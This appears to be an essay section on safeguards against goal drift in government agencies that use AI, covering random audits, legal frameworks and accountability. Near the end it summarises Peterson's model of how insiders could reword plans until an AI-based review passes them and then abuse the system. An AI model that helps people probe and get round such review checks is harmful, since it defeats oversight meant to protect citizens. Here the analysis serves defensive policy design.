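A safeguard against goal drift should still leave principals free to change their minds. If the Dutch parliament had made its childcare allowance law unchangeable, it could never have added the hardship clause it had originally left out. Safeguards should let a legislature notice when an agency's working goal has moved, then accept the new goal or return to the old one. Independent measurement and outside access to data have the best evidence. The evidence for overrides is mixed, and the other safeguards are mostly proposals.

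### Checking results without the system

An agency can check whether it is serving its purpose by thoroughly examining randomly chosen cases, whatever score the software gave them. The IRS does this with random audits of tax returns. A benefits office could do the same by reworking 1,000 of its decisions each year, including refusals. If staff found 50 wrong decisions, the true error rate would probably be between about 4 and 6.5 per cent. The office could compare that figure before and after changing software, because the software plays no part in measuring it.

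Random selection could also help measure voluntary compliance. If the agency chooses at random which of many similar people to audit, researchers can compare how audited and unaudited people file in later years and attribute the average difference to the audits. To measure the effect on people who only hear about audits, the agency would have to randomly vary its audit rate between places.

Thorough checks take skilled staff away from cases that look more promising, and they burden people who did nothing wrong. A sample of 1,000 also reveals little about small groups. If only 20 of the decisions concern people with dementia, the office can't estimate the error rate for that group with any confidence. The sample also leaves out people who never applied.

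### Letting outsiders see the data

Outside access to tax records has already helped change the IRS's priorities. The agency cut its credit audits partly because of what researchers found. To provide such access, an agency has to pay for secure systems and staff who can explain the data.

An agency that chooses which researchers get access can turn away the next team after an embarrassing result without anyone noticing. A legal right of access would prevent that. But an auditor with full access may still judge a system by the agency's preferred measure, so principals also need to tell auditors which purpose the system should serve.

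### Choosing goals and targets before tools

A legislature can write down its objective before the agency looks at any software. For example, it might ask the agency to pay every eligible household the right amount within four weeks. The agency could then reject a tool that only finds overpayments, and an auditor could judge later changes against the original objective. Denmark's programme partly reverses this order.

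Precise objectives take longer to agree on because politicians have to settle disagreements that vague ones would hide. They can also become proxy measures if drafters include only what can be counted. And if the agency is legislators' only source on what is possible, they may write its preferences into the objective. The cases of drift show why a written starting point would help, but they don't show that agencies with one drift less.

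Targets can reward staff for correcting errors that harm citizens as well as for recovering money. Under an accuracy target, finding an underpayment counts as much as finding an overpayment of the same size. The target should be the error rate in a random sample, because an agency judged by how many corrections it makes could improve its results by making more mistakes and then correcting them.

A target that counted underpayments would increase spending on benefits wherever people had received too little. It would miss harm other than lost money, such as months of worry over a false accusation. Britain already measures underpayments, so it could set such a target fairly easily, but nobody knows how managers would respond.

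### People who can overrule or replace the system

An override lets an official correct a result and leaves a record of what the system got wrong. Australia's aged-care department gave up both when it removed assessors' power to override. The two Senegalese experiments suggest that overrides help most where officials have information that the system lacks.

An agency could ask officials for reasons in a random tenth of all cases, so that agreeing with the system isn't the easier choice. This would show whether officials who agreed had looked at the file, but it would take staff time and is untested.

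An agency also needs people who can decide cases with the system switched off. Suppose an office with 100,000 claims a year decides 3 per cent of them by hand, at two hours each. That takes 6,000 hours a year, or about four full-time caseworkers. They couldn't take over the whole caseload, but they could train others and would notice when the software's decisions departed from the law.

Those jobs are hard to protect from a finance ministry that sees four people doing work a computer could do. An agency can rebuild lost capacity, as Indiana did when it returned to face-to-face help, but the IRS's staff losses show how quickly that capacity can disappear.

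### Expiry dates

If a law lets an agency use a system for only three years, the agency must then stop unless the legislature votes to continue. This time limit works like the yearly correction in the two-goal illustration, except that the legislature can also decide to keep the new balance. A time limit would have forced a decision in New York, where an emergency tool for detecting unemployment fraud became permanent.

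Legislatures have more experience with expiry dates in other fields. The US Congress has repeatedly renewed surveillance powers it first passed with an end date, though it let some lapse in 2020. An expiry date can therefore end a power, but renewal can also become routine. There is no comparable evidence on whether expiry dates prevent goal drift in agencies that use AI.

The threat of expiry has to be believable, and no parliament will let a system lapse if pensioners would go unpaid the next morning. The law should therefore end only the authority to automate, and the agency must have enough staff to keep paying people without the system, even if more slowly. Before voting on renewal, legislators also need results from a random sample of cases so that they don't have to rely on the agency's word.

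### Australia's planned framework

Australian departments must already consider automation when they prepare a bill. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) states that a system making administrative decisions under legislation needs express legal authority. Departments seeking this authority must consult the Attorney-General's Department before requesting a draft. The note adds that Senate committees will check whether the system would apply rigid criteria to decisions that officials should make on the merits of each case.

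This would help with a scheme that reaches parliament openly. Robodebt was presented to Cabinet as needing no legislation, so a check that begins with a bill might never have caught it.

A general framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies is still being planned. Public consultation on it ended in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reported that the government made it one of its AI safety priorities in July 2026. But in September, the Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that there was still no commitment to introduce transparency or safeguards.

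That month Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), which would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let people override high-risk ones, and give citizens a fast review. It would apply across the government, whereas the promised aged-care remedy covers only "clearly incorrect" results in one programme. More than 80 per cent of the people Chaney surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them, but a survey by one MP is weak evidence of national opinion.

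### The EU's duties and their delay

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output), override a result and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). An agency that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

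AI systems that grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits are high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance includes fraud-flagging software in this category, even if an official makes the final decision, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. The guidance excludes some tools that match people with suitable support and fill in their applications. An agency therefore has fewer legal duties when it uses such tools to find unmet need, which slightly offsets the financial pressure to look only for overpayments.

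According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, AI that tax authorities use in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law-enforcement AI. A European version of the IRS's audit-scoring model could therefore be exempt from these duties, unless it fell under another high-risk category, such as benefits.

The Act's oversight rule is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which is a narrower purpose than preventing goal drift. An agency might therefore comply while putting savings ahead of accurate payments. Even for automation bias, the legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. A provider that warns officials not to trust a score too much still can't reduce the backlog that leaves them no time to question it.

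Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for systems such as those used for benefits. The duties were postponed partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards.

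Public authorities have even longer to comply for systems already in use by then. The amended text of *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives them until 2 August 2030. If habit and investment make a system harder to change over time, the extension exempts the systems that most need checking for almost four more years.

### US federal rules

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The safeguards include testing, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal decisions. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, although its chief AI officer can waive requirements in some circumstances.

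Agencies must also write an impact assessment that states the system's purpose and expected benefit. An auditor could later compare that statement with what the agency does to detect drift. But the memorandum replaced one that the previous administration had issued only about a year earlier. A president can change such rules without a vote in Congress, so they protect a legislature's goals less securely than a statute would.

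### Who answers for an AI-assisted decision

Human oversight means little if nobody has to answer for the outcome. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, warn of "ethics sinks", where responsibility disappears because people treat an AI system as if it could bear the blame. An official might say that the computer refused a claim, while the supplier blames the agency's instructions.

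Schmitz and Bryson argue that accountability depends on people who respond to penalties. An official may fear demotion or prison, but an operator can delete whatever made an AI system respond to punishment. They therefore compare AI to an institution's "muscles, sinews, and ligaments", which increase its power to act but shouldn't choose its direction. Their framework has three rules:

1. Keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects.
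2. Make sure people can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
3. Introduce AI only where it doesn't weaken legitimacy, which means faithfully carrying out the legislature's will, or stewardship, which means keeping public institutions stable and capable over the long term.

Under the first rule, the accountable person must have real discretion. Otherwise that person becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they couldn't control. Australia's aged-care assessors would be in that position if the department blamed them for classifications they had no power to change.

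The second rule doesn't require officials to understand a model's inner workings. If software marks where two documents disagree, an official can check by reading both. Schmitz and Bryson think such checks will remain possible as long as laws and decisions are in a form people can read. This is convincing for a single document, but officials would still need random samples to find a bias across many cases.

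Stewardship, in the third rule, depends partly on officials having different moral views. Some will question an order or report wrongdoing that others would accept, and an agency loses that variety if it replaces its officials with one system. The agency may also come to depend on a supplier that later goes bankrupt or demands more money. Schmitz and Bryson accept that legitimacy and stewardship can conflict, but they think most agencies are inefficient enough to improve one without harming the other.

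The framework is a philosophical argument, and the paper reports no trial of it in an agency. It would help more with finding out who was responsible for goal drift than with noticing the drift, because a manager could take full responsibility for a well-tested system and still be pursuing the wrong target.

### When a later government inherits the system

Schmitz and Bryson also warn that a government with bad intentions could take over a well-run system and turn it against the public. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) formally models how this might happen. Because AI outputs are uncertain, agencies add fixed thresholds, standard reasons and records so that reviewers can check the outputs. This creates a stable boundary, which Peterson calls the "alignment surface", between actions that pass review and actions that are flagged. A later government can learn where the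 boundary is by rewording a plan until it passes.

A new leader might want a regulator to harass political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, the leader would need many officials to apply the rules selectively, and some might refuse or talk to a journalist. If a language model handled the reviews, a few insiders could revise the cases against opponents until they passed review, and could produce plausible reasons for thousands of them.

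Peterson models this as a search. If each attempt has a probability *q* of passing review, doing serious damage and lasting long enough to matter, the probability that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table uses invented numbers, starting with 50 types of decision and 20 attempts at each.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
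|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| AI reviews twice as many types of decision | 2,000 | 0.1% | 86% |
| Only 2 attempts allowed at each | 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Separate review halves the chance per attempt | 1,000 | 0.05% | 39% |
| Faster remedies halve it again | 1,000 | 0.025% | 22% |

Standard procedures also make openly illegal acts easier to detect. Suppose a first reform cuts a would-be autocrat's chance of succeeding through open abuse from 50 to 20 per cent, but raises the chance of succeeding through a hidden route from 5 to 10 per cent. The chance that at least one route works falls from about 53 to 28 per cent. If a second reform cuts the chance of success through open abuse only to 18 per cent but doubles the chance through the hidden route to 20 per cent, the total rises to 34 per cent, so the same kind of reform can help at first and do harm later.

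Pressure to save money or handle a crisis can push an agency past that point before it has adequate safeguards. A later democratic government may not fully reverse the change, because rebuilding a large system is expensive and the remaining danger is hard to see.

Peterson's possible answers correspond to the last three rows of the table. Agencies can limit how many versions of a plan political leaders can submit for review. They can also separate the people who review plans from those who carry them out, so that insiders can't immediately use what they learn from a rejection. Courts or other bodies can reverse abuses faster. These measures require legal authority and independent staff, so a government has to establish them in advance.

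The argument is a model, and Peterson has not tested it on data. It predicts that after a change of government, disputed actions will pass review more often in agencies where AI handles more decisions and insiders can quickly learn from rejections. The danger should be smaller where AI only advises. Clearer rules might also leave fewer ambiguous cases to exploit, and Peterson accepts that this could cancel the effect if it happened fast enough. The tactic also does not require AI, since officials edited the warnings out of the Robodebt proposal by hand.

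A strict limit on attempts would also slow down honest governments, since a newly elected party may need many drafts to turn its programme into workable rules. The limit should therefore apply only to changes made inside an agency, so that parliament can still amend the law as often as it likes. Citizens need to know the criteria behind decisions about them, even though publishing those criteria also helps insiders. An agency could give overseers an advantage by sending every rejected draft to an independent auditor, who would then see a plan's earlier versions as well as the one that passed.
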